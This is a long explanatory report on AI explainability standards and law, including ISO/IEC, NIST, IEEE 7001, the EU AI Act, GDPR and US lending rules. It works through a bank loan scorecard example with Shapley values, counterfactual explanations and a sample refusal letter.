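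Level 4 gives the tester the most to work with, because a plausible but false explanation is much harder to maintain when anyone can check its predictions. She could ask what would happen if the refused applicant's account were more than two years old. The system should answer that the score would rise to 70 and the applicant would pass. She can then enter that case and compare the result. If the system instead answered that the applicant would pass with lower debts, she could enter a file with no debts, get a score of 50 again, and know that the answer was false.

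IEEE 7001 defines transparency as providing information that is honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to the person receiving it. A justification in the TS 6254 sense would not be enough to meet this definition.

The standard lets designers choose a target level for each group instead of setting one level that every system must reach. The bank might aim for level 4 for its officers while doing nothing for anyone else. The applicant never operates the scorecard, so she probably belongs with the general public, and a high level for users would not guarantee her anything. The levels also describe what the system or its maker provides, so a system could be at level 4 even if the officer using it never asked it a question.

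### Australia's technical standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard*, first issued in July 2025, is for federal government agencies. It consists of numbered statements, each with criteria that are either required or recommended. An agency must satisfy the required criteria to meet the standard, whether it builds or buys a system. Each criterion has explanatory notes, which are not mandatory unless the standard specifies otherwise.

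Suppose an Australian agency uses a scorecard like the bank's to decide on hardship loans. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 5*, on explainability, has three criteria, but only criterion 12 is required. The agency must explain the AI system and the technology it uses, including the system's capabilities and limitations. According to the notes, this may include how the agency traded cost against performance, whether the system learns from users' behaviour, and which situations need a person to step in. The agency could meet the criterion by explaining that the scorecard deducts points for certain facts, that it cannot take into account why someone has moved, and that an officer makes the final decision.

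Criterion 13 recommends explaining outputs to end users. The notes give priority to outputs with serious consequences, errors and high-risk situations. They also advise agencies to avoid explanations that are "confusing or misleading". This advice applies directly to the letter about debts, but it appears in a non-mandatory note to a recommended criterion, so an agency could send such a letter and still meet Statement 5.

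Under criterion 14, which is also recommended, agencies should explain how the system uses and shares data. The notes mention who can access the data and whether the agency has used, or will use, data that identifies people to train the system.

Criterion 12 does not name an audience. The notes suggest tailoring explanations to different kinds of reader on a need-to-know basis, and the glossary describes model explainability as giving reasons to "authorised humans". Both phrases fit officials better than applicants. Criterion 13 names end users, but it is unclear whether a refused applicant is one. Elsewhere, the Digital Transformation Agency counts members of the public among "users who are directly or indirectly impacted by AI systems", which would include the applicant.

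Other parts of the standard support Statement 5. Agencies must make their systems auditable from end to end, indicate when someone is interacting with AI, and design ways for people to give feedback. They should also involve users in the design and try to keep staff from relying on AI too much or too little. These measures could expose a misleading letter, even though no required criterion in Statement 5 covers the letters.

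The standard applies to AI products for administrative decision-making, but it lists "automated decision-making" as out of scope and links to separate guidance. An agency whose officers sign each refusal is clearly covered. If it removed the officers and let the scorecard decide alone, it might reasonably argue that the standard was optional, even though applicants would need explanations most in that case.

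### How the documents compare

An organisation can write any of these documents into a control under ISO/IEC 42001. The table shows what each one calls for without such a control.

| Document | Who is bound | What must be explained | To whom | Must anyone test that the reader understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule adopts it | No minimum; it classifies information about context, system, model and dataset | Stakeholders, according to their needs | No |
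| NIST framework, MEASURE 2.8 and 2.9 | Nobody; use is voluntary | The model, and its output in context | Not fixed; the Playbook covers operators, users and people subject to decisions | No; the Playbook suggests it |
| NISTIR 8312 | Nobody; it is a research report | Reasons for outputs or processes, accurately | The intended audience | No set test, though explanations should be understandable |
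| NIST draft on public documentation | Those who claim conformity | Which model or dataset the document describes; more under some profiles | The public | No; it recommends user testing where the organisation's objectives call for it |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Those who claim conformity or agree to it by contract | Depends on the level; from level 3, what the system has just done | Five groups, each with its own levels | Not in the levels for users, which describe what the system or its maker provides |
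| Australian standard, Statement 5 | Federal agencies that adopt the standard | The system, its capabilities and its limits; outputs and data use are only recommended | No audience named for the system; end users for outputs | Not under Statement 5 |

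## What do EU law, US law and their supporting standards add?

The documents in that table are voluntary for a private bank, but the AI Act is binding if the bank lends in the European Union. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk" and attaches duties to them. It covers the scorecard if a learning algorithm derived the deductions from past borrowers' records. A points table that staff wrote by hand would probably fall outside the Act, because the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined by people.

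The duties fall on two roles. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. If a vendor builds a scorecard and a bank rents it, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own scorecard is both.

### Instructions for the bank

Under Article 13, the vendor must make the scorecard "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The vendor must also supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions for use. These cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and its metrics, known circumstances that could create risks, and arrangements for human oversight.

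Two items in the list concern explanation: the system's technical capability to provide information that helps explain its output, and information that helps deployers interpret that output. Both apply only "where applicable", so the vendor of an opaque neural network might argue that its product has no such capability to describe. The general design duty has no such qualifier, so a vendor whose system gave the bank only the number 50, with nothing to help interpret it, would still have trouble showing compliance.

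One page listing the scorecard's deductions and pass mark would let the loan officer interpret a score of 50. Article 13 does not cover what he then writes to the applicant.

### A file for the authorities

Article 11 requires the vendor to prepare technical documentation before it puts the scorecard on the market, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, and how much the different parameters matter. The vendor must also assess which technical measures deployers need in order to interpret the outputs. Regulators can ask for this file for ten years after the system goes on the market.

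An authority that read it would learn that the scorecard penalises people for moving house, and why the vendor thought that reasonable. The applicant has no right to see it, but she could complain to an equality body, which can obtain the documentation from the market surveillance authority if its work requires it. That route comes from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026. It also lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", supply the Annex IV elements on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up.

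The amendments also cover a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one. If the bank bought a general chatbot and made it score loan applicants, the bank would become the provider and would have to produce the file. The original supplier would have to give the bank technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

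### An explanation for the applicant

Article 86 is the only one of these duties that the bank owes to the applicant. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure.

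The letter about her debts would fail the first half of that test because it does not mention the scorecard. The second half is harder to apply, since an officer who sincerely considered her debts could call them a main element of his decision even though the score had already determined it. The Article does not require the stated elements to match what the model used, and a court would have to decide how closely the two must correspond.

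There is also a gap between the vendor's duties and the bank's. The bank owes the explanation under Article 86, but if it uses a vendor's model that it cannot inspect, it may know only the score. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to meet their obligations in one section of the Act, and Article 86 is outside that section. The instructions for use would probably contain enough to explain a scorecard. If the model is an opaque neural network, a careful bank would require the vendor by contract to supply the reasons it needs.

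### General-purpose models

If the bank also builds a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, it will probably start from another company's large language model. Article 53 covers companies that supply such general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The supplier must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and provide it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Finally, it must publish a summary of the content used for training. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

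The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for these suppliers in July 2025. Its transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, which collects the required information in one document and shows who may receive each item. Intended uses, the acceptable use policy, licences, and input and output formats go to both the authorities and companies building on the model. Figures on training computation and energy use go only to the authorities. The form also covers the main design choices in training and the reasons for them.

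A supplier that signs the code agrees to keep each version of the form for ten years after the model's release. It also agrees to answer justified requests for further information from companies building on the model, normally within 14 days. The code encourages suppliers to consider publishing some of the form's contents but doesn't require them to publish any.

The form helps the bank choose a model and decide what the chatbot should not attempt, but it would not help an applicant understand why the chatbot had told her she would qualify.

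### When the duties begin

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties days before most of them were due to apply. According to a recital in the amending regulation, one reason was that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives the information | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, instructions for use | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
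| Article 11, technical documentation | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities and the bodies that assess conformity | The same two dates |
| Article 86, explanation | Deployer | The person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably 2 December 2027 in effect |
| Article 53, model documentation | Supplier of a general-purpose model | Authorities on request, and companies building on the model | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

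A separate duty in Article 50 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 began to apply in August 2026 with the rest of the Act, because the amendments postponed the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But a transitional rule in Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service when the postponed sections begin to apply on 2 December 2027, unless the system's design changes significantly after that date. Any scorecard in use today will have entered service before then. On this reading, an applicant refused this year has no enforceable right under Article 86.

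If the vendor never significantly changes the scorecard, the Act might never require the bank to explain its refusals. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

### What the applicant can already demand

Until then, she has to rely on data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

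A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's finances inadequate. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor justified withholding it. That decision became final, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing it refused to do so, saying the company had already done enough. CK challenged the refusal, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

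The Court said the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" when it used CK's personal data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the process would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

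For the scorecard, this would mean telling the applicant about her two deductions and that she would have passed with an older account. The officer's letter fails because the bank did not actually apply its debt rule. In the terms of TS 6254, the Court requires a rationale, which even a sound justification cannot replace. The Court also links the right to the person's need to understand the decision well enough to contest it.

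Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, but the Court held that this does not justify an automatic refusal. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that would, as a rule, have denied access whenever it endangered a business secret. An official or judge would therefore decide whether the scorecard's vendor could keep its full points table confidential, and even if it could, the applicant might still learn about her own two deductions.

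The main weakness of this right is that it is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, and at the bank a loan officer signs each refusal. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The right therefore probably covers applicants at a bank whose officers always follow the score, but it may not cover those at a bank whose officers weigh each file and sometimes overrule the score. Article 86 will eventually help this second group, because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output.

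### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

The phrase "sufficiently transparent" gives the vendor's engineers little guidance. EU product law fills such gaps with *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to European Ombudsman papers on the process, the Commission assesses each finished standard and, if the assessment is positive, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers, though an authority can still prove otherwise.

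The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and the standard sets out how to build one. Banks can meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules in financial services law, so EN 18286 is more useful to the vendor than to the bank.

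The public draft of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) defines "quality" as characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, not customer satisfaction. It also defines "requirement" more narrowly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It omits the words "generally implied", so a need or expectation must be both stated and obligatory. A loan applicant's expectation that the lender will explain a refusal therefore counts only if the law supports it, even if lenders customarily give reasons.

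The communication clause begins much like the one in ISO/IEC 42001 but is more specific. The provider must have procedures for dealing with authorities and be able to answer their reasoned requests within an appropriate time. If a system does not conform, the provider must inform the relevant parties on a list that includes market surveillance authorities, importers and deployers, but not the people affected by the system. After a faulty update to the scorecard, the vendor would have to warn the bank, but this clause would not require anyone to warn applicants who were wrongly refused.

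Each document has different readers. The quality management system documentation is for auditors. The provider writes it in an official EU language, and it covers all the AI systems managed under that quality management system. Each AI system also needs technical documentation detailed enough to show the authorities that it complies. The instructions for use are for deployers, and must explain clearly and accessibly how to use the system and its outputs. Where applicable, they also set out what deployers should do so that affected people can contribute to monitoring after the system goes on sale. This could give the refused applicant a way to report the problem, but not a right to be told the reasons.

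The draft's design clause is its most useful part for explanation, although it does not mention explanation. The vendor must translate the law into explicit system features, including features for transparency and human oversight. Each feature must be unambiguous and possible to verify or validate. Tests need acceptance limits, numerical or otherwise, that are set in advance.

For the scorecard, a feature might read: "The officer's screen lists every deduction and the points lost." The vendor could run 500 invented applicants through the system and reject the release if any list failed to match the score. This test would stop the screen from giving a false reason, but an officer could still ignore the screen and write about debts, because his letter is the bank's responsibility. The draft does not require this particular feature. A vendor that wrote only "the screen shows the score" would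 meet the literal wording of the design clause unless an auditor objected that a score alone does not satisfy Article 13.

### What the presumption covers

Annex ZA of the draft contains a table matching the draft's clauses to Articles of the Act, and a presumption of conformity can only cover what the table lists. It lists Article 72 (on monitoring systems after sale), almost all of Article 17, and the first sentence of Article 11, which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation in time and keep it current. The table omits the required contents of that documentation, which are set out later in Article 11 and in Annex IV, and it omits Articles 13 and 86 entirely. A vendor could therefore follow every clause on instructions for use and still gain no presumption that a bank can interpret its scores.

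Even the presumption for Article 17 is open to argument. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes the presumption for high-risk systems as covering Articles 9 to 15. Article 40, the Act's provision on the presumption, also refers to the section containing those Articles, and Article 17 is in the next section. The Commission cited EN 18286 anyway. The 2026 amendments mention a presumption for both sections, but only in a passage about future standards for AI in regulated products. A vendor can reasonably rely on EN 18286, though a court could read Article 40 more narrowly.

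ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption at all, for the plain legal reason that the Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal.

Its content would also make it difficult to cite. Annex D of the draft compares the two standards clause by clause and lists a counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for most headings, including leadership, planning and support. It lists none for the strategy for regulatory compliance or for the chapter on operation and control, which covers monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Because Annex D only pairs headings, it can make the two standards look more similar than they are. For example, both have a clause on documented information, but only the draft addresses its documentation to auditors and authorities checking compliance with the Act.

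Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compare the two standards in *EN 18286*, a set of slides for clients of the certification body BSI. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, while EN 18286 concerns whether each of a defined set of systems complies with the Act throughout its life. The slides describe a working ISO/IEC 42001 system as a "management chassis" for the newer standard. They also point out that organisations can choose which ISO/IEC 42001 controls on design and data to apply, whereas Article 17 makes the corresponding elements compulsory. The vendor therefore cannot drop one of these elements even if its own risk assessment finds it unnecessary.

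Under Article 43, providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own conformity, so no independent body has to check the scorecard's instructions before the bank starts using it. In the slides from BSI, which sells certification and testing, Naderi and colleagues go too far when they state that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party conformity assessment.

The slides also show that the text changed after the public draft. They cite a note in the final draft that limits "provider" to the provider of a high-risk system, which the October 2025 definition did not do.

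### The transparency standard is still a draft

Requirements for Article 13 belong in a different document, prEN 18229-2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a standards catalogue entry, lists the document's title as "Transparency" and its contents as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that place AI systems on the market. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's project page, lists the same scope under an older title, "Accuracy and robustness", and dates the German edition of the draft January 2027. The text is not final, so the Commission cannot yet have cited it.

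The titles are muddled because the plan changed repeatedly. The Serbian standards body ISS recorded the original plan, in which one document would cover logging, transparency and human oversight. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still put transparency and human oversight together in Part 3. They have since become separate parts.

The other two parts are further ahead. Part 1, on logging, went out for comment in May 2026. Its contents page, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists a clause on what to put in the technical documentation and instructions for use. Without a log of what the scorecard received and returned, the bank may be unable to reconstruct and explain an old refusal. Part 3 now deals only with human oversight, and DIN took comments on it until 7 October 2026.

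In the meantime, the vendor has to decide for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means. The public draft of EN 18286 allows a provider to use other standards or its own technical solution if it documents and justifies the choice and supplies objective evidence that the system meets the legal requirement. The vendor could choose a method from TS 6254 or adopt a level from IEEE 7001, but it would have to defend that choice to an authority without a presumption of conformity.

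### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lending law already covers the applicant's letter, though it doesn't mention AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. If the refusal is based on a scoring system, the lender can cite only factors in that system.

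The letter about debts would therefore breach the US rule, which would require the bank to cite the move and the new account. The rule applies equally to a neural network and a points table that staff wrote by hand. It does not require the lender to say what change would have produced a different answer, the form of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

### California's published reports

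The newer US rules cover documents about models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*, defined as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report on their website when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer.

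Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. Under the law, a model card or system card counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

SB 53 regulates accuracy more directly than most of the standards do. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. These developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

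The threshold excludes highly capable models trained with slightly less computation, and the bank's scorecard falls far below it. Developers don't have to explain individual outputs in the report. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers have to comply unless a court, Congress or California displaces the law.

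### Model cards as a condition of federal contracts

The US federal government influences AI developers through its purchasing. Memorandum M-26-04, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued on 11 December 2025, sets out what federal agencies must require when they buy large language models. It implements an executive order requiring those models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

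At a minimum, an agency must obtain four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- resources that help staff use the product
- a way for users to report outputs that breach the two principles.

An agency that needs more information can ask about training, evaluations, and changes that other companies have made to the model. It should avoid demanding model weights or similarly sensitive technical data where practicable.

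The memo makes documentation a condition of sale, which gives vendors a commercial reason to write it. But the memo focuses on political bias and factual accuracy, and the agency does not have to publish the documentation it receives. If a federal lending programme used such a model to draft refusal letters, its officials would have the model card, but an applicant would see it only if the vendor or the agency chose to release it.

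## What goes into an explainability plan?

An explainability plan sets out who needs an explanation of an AI system, what they need to know, and how the organisation will produce, deliver and test the explanation. No major AI standard appears to define the term. It is not among the 30 terms that TS 6254 defines, and IEEE's *Standard for XAI* sets requirements for calling a system partly or fully explainable, not for planning explanations. An organisation that wants a plan has to assemble one from guidance written for other purposes.

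Most of the material for an explainability plan comes from two documents. TS 6254 covers stakeholders' objectives, the work at each stage of a system's life, the properties of explanation needs, and the available methods. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), produced *Explaining decisions made with AI* with The Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and AI. The guidance sets out six types of explanation, staff roles and the records to keep.

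### The UK guidance is under review

The UK guidance dates from May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year*). It describes good practice and is not a statutory code, according to *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute. The ICO put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 and changed the rules on automated decisions.

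Regulations taking effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), a note by the law firm Burges Salmon. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in October the ICO was still gathering evidence for the code and still listed the 2020 guidance among the documents it was building on.

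The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) is stricter about significant decisions that involve no meaningful human judgement. Under the draft, an organisation must explain the particular outcome to the person affected, and cannot simply repeat the general description in its privacy notice. A loan applicant might need to know which data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it found. A bank can build its plan on the 2020 guidance but should check its letters to applicants against this draft.

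### A new scorecard

Suppose the bank now lends in Britain and replaces its old scorecard with a formula:

score = 500 + 2 × income (in £ thousand) − 3 × debt ratio (%) + 5 × years in current job

The debt ratio is the share of income that goes to debt repayments, so this model, unlike the old one, uses debt. The bank lends to people who score 500 or more. A loan officer reviews each refusal and can overrule it.

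The average applicant earns £40,000, has a debt ratio of 30% and has spent six years in the job, which gives a score of 520. A new applicant earns £35,000, has a debt ratio of 45% and has spent four years in her job. She scores 455 and misses the cut-off by 45 points.

### Readers and their decisions

ISO/IEC describe objectives for ten kinds of stakeholder, from developers and data providers to auditors and the people a system makes decisions about. They point out that an explanation's usefulness can depend on what the reader will do with it, so the bank should write down the decision each reader faces. In one of their examples, a judge has a tool that scores the risk of releasing defendants on bail. She needs a global explanation to decide whether to use the tool at all, and a local one to decide how far to trust its score for a particular defendant.

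TS 6254 also names properties for describing what each reader needs, including expertise, scope, completeness and depth. The bank's entries might look like this:

| Reader | Decision to make | Expertise | Scope | Completeness and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Correct an error, ask for a review, or change something and reapply | None assumed | Her own refusal | The main reason and a realistic change, without the formula |
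| Loan officer | Accept or overrule the score | Knows lending but not statistics | One file, and the scorecard's general limits | All three factors, with points |
| Auditor | Judge whether letters match the model and whether any group does badly | Trained in statistics | All decisions | Formula, data sources, versions and test results |

The bank could easily get the applicant's row wrong by guessing. The ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* recommends consulting colleagues who design, buy, test and run the system and, if possible, customers. Customers might say, for instance, that they understand "monthly repayments" but not "debt ratio".

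The form of each explanation follows from the table. TS 6254 lists numeric, visual, textual, structured and example-based explanations, as well as interactive tools. A letter suits the applicant, and a structured file suits the auditor. An online calculator would let the applicant try different repayments.

### Six types of explanation

The next step is to choose the content. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types, which the bank could apply to the applicant as follows:

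| Type | What the bank could tell her |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Her debt ratio was the main reason for the refusal |
| Responsibility | Which team runs the scorecard, and who can review the decision |
| Data | The income, debt and employment figures it used, and where each came from |
| Fairness | How the bank checks for bias, and whether similar applicants got the same result |
| Safety and performance | How accurate the scorecard is, and how the bank monitors it |
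| Impact | How the decision could affect her, preferably explained before she applies |

Each type has a process side, which covers how the organisation governs the system, and an outcome side, which covers the particular decision. For data, the process side might be how the bank checked the records it used to build the formula, and the outcome side would be that the 45% came from a credit agency's report.

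The ICO expects rationale and responsibility explanations to be priorities in most cases and recommends making the other relevant types available too. The organisation should record why it prioritised the types it did. The ICO's *Documentation* bases the level of detail on risk, so a system that recommends groceries or films needs less detailed documentation than one used in recruitment.

To avoid another misleading letter, the bank's plan should define "rationale" as the reasons the model actually used and require explanations to give them. The ICO's detailed advice on rationale concerns how the system turned inputs into an output. But the ICO also describes the primary aim of explaining a decision as "justifying a particular result", which a loan officer could read as permission to give any sound reason.

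### Interpretable model or post hoc method

The ICO's list of records includes whether the organisation could use "maximally interpretable" techniques and, if not, why not. The bank's formula would easily qualify as one because it has what TS 6254 calls *simulatability*, meaning that people can apply its criteria in their heads and arrive at the output.

If the bank preferred a neural network, it would need a post hoc method, and the ICO would expect it to record the risks and why the method was good enough. The bank would also have to choose among many such methods. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scores them against the Act's provisions on explanation. Methods with strong faithfulness and robustness repeatedly rank near the top, but the scores depend on context and careful set-up, and a high score does not guarantee compliance.

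### How Shapley values work

Even with a simple formula, the multipliers do not show what mattered most for one person. Years in the job has the largest multiplier, at five points a year, but this applicant is only two years below average. To find each factor's contribution, the bank multiplies the gap between her value and the average by the factor's multiplier:

| Factor | Calculation | Contribution |
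|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 × (35 − 40) | −10 |
| Debt ratio | −3 × (45 − 30) | −45 |
| Years in job | 5 × (4 − 6) | −10 |
| Total | | −65 |

Her score is 455, which is the average of 520 minus 65. These contributions are called *Shapley values*, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it.

The general method starts from the average applicant, swaps in this applicant's values one at a time, and measures how much each swap changes the score. The change can depend on which values are already in place, so the method repeats the swaps in every possible order and averages the changes for each factor. The bank's formula has three factors, which give six possible orders. All six produce the same answer because each factor adds or subtracts its points regardless of the others.

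That changes if factors interact. Suppose the bank deducts a further 30 points from anyone who has both a debt ratio above 40% and less than five years in the job. The applicant's score falls to 425. Whichever of the two factors the method swaps in last triggers the penalty and gets the blame for it:

| Order | Debt ratio | Years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio before years | −45 | −40 |
| Years before debt ratio | −75 | −10 |
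| Average (Shapley value) | −60 | −25 |

With −10 for income, the contributions still add up to the right score. But an average debt ratio would gain the applicant 75 points, not the 60 she might infer, because the penalty would disappear as well.

Misreadings can be much worse than this in complex models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, examine SHAP, one of the most widely used methods based on Shapley values. Their plot of SHAP values for age in a heart disease model suggested a patient's predicted risk would rise with age, but the prediction fell when they raised the patient's age and kept everything else fixed. Such a plot is guaranteed to show how the prediction changes only if the model is *additive*, meaning each factor contributes separately, as in the bank's original formula.

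Shapley values also explain why the applicant scored 65 points below average, when she may want to know why she missed the cut-off, which was 45 points above her score. With average income and average time in the job, she would have scored 475, and the bank would still have refused her. An average debt ratio alone would have brought her to the cut-off of 500.

### How counterfactual explanations work

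A *counterfactual explanation* describes a similar case that would have had a different result. The applicant needs 45 more points, and each percentage point of debt ratio takes three off her score, so a ratio of 30% would have been enough. An income of £57,500 or 13 years in the job would also have worked. The bank should choose the change she can most realistically make, which here is probably lowering her debt ratio.

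These alternatives each change one factor and hold the rest fixed, but in real life factors move together. If the applicant earned more while her repayments stayed the same, her debt ratio would fall too, and an income of £44,000 would be enough. A letter that told her to earn £57,500 would be consistent with the formula but would overstate the income she needs.

According to Günther and colleagues, people tend to assume that going beyond the target in such advice will also work, that small changes in their other circumstances won't matter, and that the same advice holds for similar applicants. In the bank's formula, a debt ratio below the target always helps, but a target of exactly 30% leaves no margin. If the applicant's income had fallen by £1,000 when she reapplied, she would score 498. A target of 28% would leave her six points to spare.

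Günther and colleagues propose attaching an *explanation card* that states which conclusions are safe, so that readers don't have to work this out. Their sample card uses a decision tree they trained on German credit data. The card advises a refused applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks, and warns that this advice stays valid only if she does not open a checking account, a condition few people would think of themselves.

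### What each reader receives

Using these results, the bank could write to the applicant:

> We have refused your loan application. Our scoring system gave you 455 points, and we normally lend at 500 or more. A loan officer checked your file and agreed with the result. The main reason is that debt repayments take 45% of your income. If you had been paying £815 a month or less, instead of about £1,310, you would have passed. This assumes that you earn at least £35,000 and have been in your job for at least four years. We may change our scoring, so this is not a promise to lend. Your online account shows the figures we used. If any of your details are wrong, or you would like someone else to review the decision, you can contact the lending review team.

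The repayment of £815 comes from the 28% target, and the second paragraph does the work of an explanation card.

The loan officer sees the score, the cut-off and the three contributions, with the source and date of each figure. The screen also shows the scorecard's error rate for applicants near the cut-off and the grounds for overruling the score. If the applicant's papers show she has just paid off a car loan, the officer can correct her debt ratio and run the score again. He must also record his own reasons for the decision, because the ICO expects an organisation to explain any human judgement that went into it.

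The auditor receives the formula and its version history, the averages used to calculate the contributions, and a log of inputs, scores, overrides and letters. With these she can recalculate the 455 and check that the letter names the right factor.

She will also need refusal rates for different groups. The ICO suggests testing whether a similar person of a different ethnicity or gender would get the same decision. The bank's formula uses neither, so it would always pass that test. It could still disadvantage women who have changed jobs after having children, because it rewards time in the current job.

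### Risks of a correct explanation

An accurate explanation can still do harm. TS 6254 has an annex on concerns and limitations, which the final draft groups under human cognitive biases, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and communication.

Over-interpretation is one of the biases. The applicant might take the letter as financial advice, or as a guarantee that the bank will lend to her once her repayments fall. The officer might read the contributions as proof that staying in one job for a long time makes people repay, when they only show how the formula reached its result. It can help to state clearly what does not follow from an explanation, as in the letter's "not a promise to lend".

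The officer is more likely to find the explanation too persuasive. Three precise numbers that add up to the score look authoritative, even if one of them comes from an outdated debt figure. The bank could plant wrong figures in some training files and count how many the officers catch. If they catch few, the screen may be making the score too convincing.

If the bank put all six types of explanation into one letter, the reader would get too much information. The ICO warns of "explanation fatigue" and suggests a layered approach, with the priority explanations first and the others easy to find.

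Security is the hardest of these risks to remove. An applicant who knows exactly what counts could move a debt to a relative for a month before applying. Keeping the formula secret would not prevent this alone, because the formula has only four fixed numbers (500, 2, −3 and 5), and four applicants who compared their scores and personal figures could usually work them out. The bank might do better to verify debts than to withhold reasons. Example-based explanations also raise a privacy problem, because a description of a similar applicant who got a loan might identify a real customer.

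### Owners at each stage

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) finds that research on explainability acknowledges the needs of different stakeholders but mostly lacks a life-cycle view. TS 6254 does follow the life cycle, from inception to retirement. The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* describes who contributes to an explanation, including a product manager, developers, compliance staff, senior managers and "implementers", who use the output to make decisions. At the bank, these are the loan officers. The bank could combine the two documents like this:

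| Stage | Work | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | List readers, their decisions and the types of explanation | Product manager |
| Design and development | Choose the model; build the screen and the letter template | Developers |
| Verification and validation | Test accuracy and comprehension | Developers, with compliance staff checking the results |
| Deployment | Train loan officers | Product manager |
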